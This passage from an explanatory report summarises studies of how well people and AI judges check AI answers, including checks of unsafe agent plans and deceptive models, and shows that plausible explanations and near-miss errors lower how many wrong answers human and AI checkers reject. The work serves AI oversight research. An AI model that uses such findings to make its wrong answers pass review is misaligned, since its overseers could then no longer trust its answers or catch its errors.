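When people lack the knowledge to check an answer, another AI system could help them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 416 people and 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. The human verdict was the most common answer among three people.

They tried two kinds of help. In one, the AI model Sonnet gave up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini divided the question into parts, filled in the parts where its confidence was high, and left the rest for the person to fill in.

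| Help | Accuracy overall | When the model alone was wrong | When the model alone was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's possible answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | 7.3 points higher |
| Gemini's division into parts | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | 11.5 points higher |

Overall accuracy hardly changed because, with help, people made fewer mistakes of their own but also corrected fewer of the model's. Sonnet alone was wrong on 34.7% of the questions. Accuracy on those questions fell by 16.1 points, which lowered overall accuracy by about 5.6 points. Accuracy on the other questions rose by 7.3 points, which added back about 4.8.

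Shi and colleagues say these comparisons are observational and don't show causal effects of the help. In the table, "wrong" and "right" refer to answers the models gave separately, which could differ from the advice a particular person saw.

The results for one set of agents' plans resemble a shift in the criterion, with people less ready to call a plan unsafe when they had a model's help. They recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. With help, they also raised fewer false alarms about safe plans.

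Offering alternatives did little to expose errors. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in a set of questions about deception, and 16% in a set about values. Random choice would have been right at least a third of the time. Participants didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they seem to have found its wrong answers more convincing than the right ones.

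People working alone can correctly answer some questions that a model gets wrong, because their mistakes differ from the model's. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for Sonnet's and Gemini's errors. Always picking the right answer when either source had it would have given a score of 78–79% with a person and a model, compared with 75% with the two models. No one yet has a reliable way to make that choice. Shi and colleagues tried 260 ways to choose automatically, and on average even the best version of each did slightly worse than the better of the two sources.

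### Plausible errors and AI checkers

An AI system could also do the checking, but it may have the same difficulty with near-miss errors as people do. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small model, on 1,929 general-knowledge questions. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one plausible wrong answer close in meaning to the right one, one that was on the same topic but clearly wrong, and one from an unrelated subject. Gemma's sensitivity to errors (d′, where higher is better) was 2.57 for the plausible answers and 5.08 for the unrelated ones. This resembles the Moses illusion, in which people miss the error more often when a question about Noah's ark names Moses instead of Noah than when it names Nixon.

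Gemma was even worse at checking its own answers, with a d′ of 1.67. It approved 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. A model's own errors are the answers it originally rated most likely, so it may tend to rate them as plausible during a check. When Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma to verify its answers and try again, its accuracy rose only from 75.5% to 79.2%.

A plausible explanation also sways AI checkers. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, including medical scans and charts. The models judged the same answers with and without an explanation.

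| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

On average, explanations made the models more willing to accept any answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′). Explanations had a similar effect on people in the experiment with Theta. Ordinary justifications were as effective as arguments that GPT-5.4 mini had written using dozens of persuasion techniques. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so the change would have been hard to notice from accuracy alone.

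Two of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. But more capable models were not reliably harder to mislead. Gemini 3 Flash, which answered the most questions correctly by itself, rejected 40.6% of the wrong answers without an explanation and only 30–33% with one. Explanations also misled models on a separate set of easy questions, 93.2% of which the models could answer themselves. Persuasive arguments lowered their rejection of wrong answers on this set from 84% to 77%.

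In a further test with 12 models, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around the object that the answer named. The models rejected 73.0% of wrong answers that came without an explanation, 57.5% of those with an explanation, and 50.3% of those with both an explanation and a box. The box drew attention to the object but was not evidence that the answer was right. Telling models to judge conservatively, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average, but the effect varied by model.

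### New evidence and calls for care

Signal detection theory shows why new evidence can do more than a call for care. If a reader combines their own impression with an independent piece of evidence in the best possible way, then:

combined d′ = √(reader's d′² + evidence's d′²)

A reader might have a d′ of 0.7, about the level for near-miss errors in Nahar and colleagues' first experiment. That reader could become more suspicious or consult a source whose d′ is 1.5. The figures below are invented.

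| Invented case | False alarms | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Reader alone | 10% | 28% |
| More suspicious reader | 20% | 44% |
| Reader with independent evidence | 10% | 65% |

A warning can help by leading people to look for evidence. This works best when the evidence is easy to find, as with the coloured cells. Programmers also fixed more hidden faults after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed, perhaps because they then chose more revealing tests. But if people can't find or understand the evidence, being more careful mainly changes how often they object. For example, more suspicion would not have corrected the mistake of the reviewers who rejected the correct emissions figure.

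The formula also assumes that the evidence is independent of the answer. An explanation from the same model usually isn't independent, since the model can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. A second model is only partly independent if it makes many of the same mistakes. A web page or a test result is more useful because it can contradict the AI.

Even good evidence helps people catch an error only if it covers the detail that is wrong. A source on the right subject will agree with most of an answer that is nearly right, which may reassure a reader who only skims it. In the emissions tables, some of the AI's wrong figures appeared on the page under a different year or scope, and people accepted about 23% of these. To catch the error, they had to check the row and column as well as find the number.
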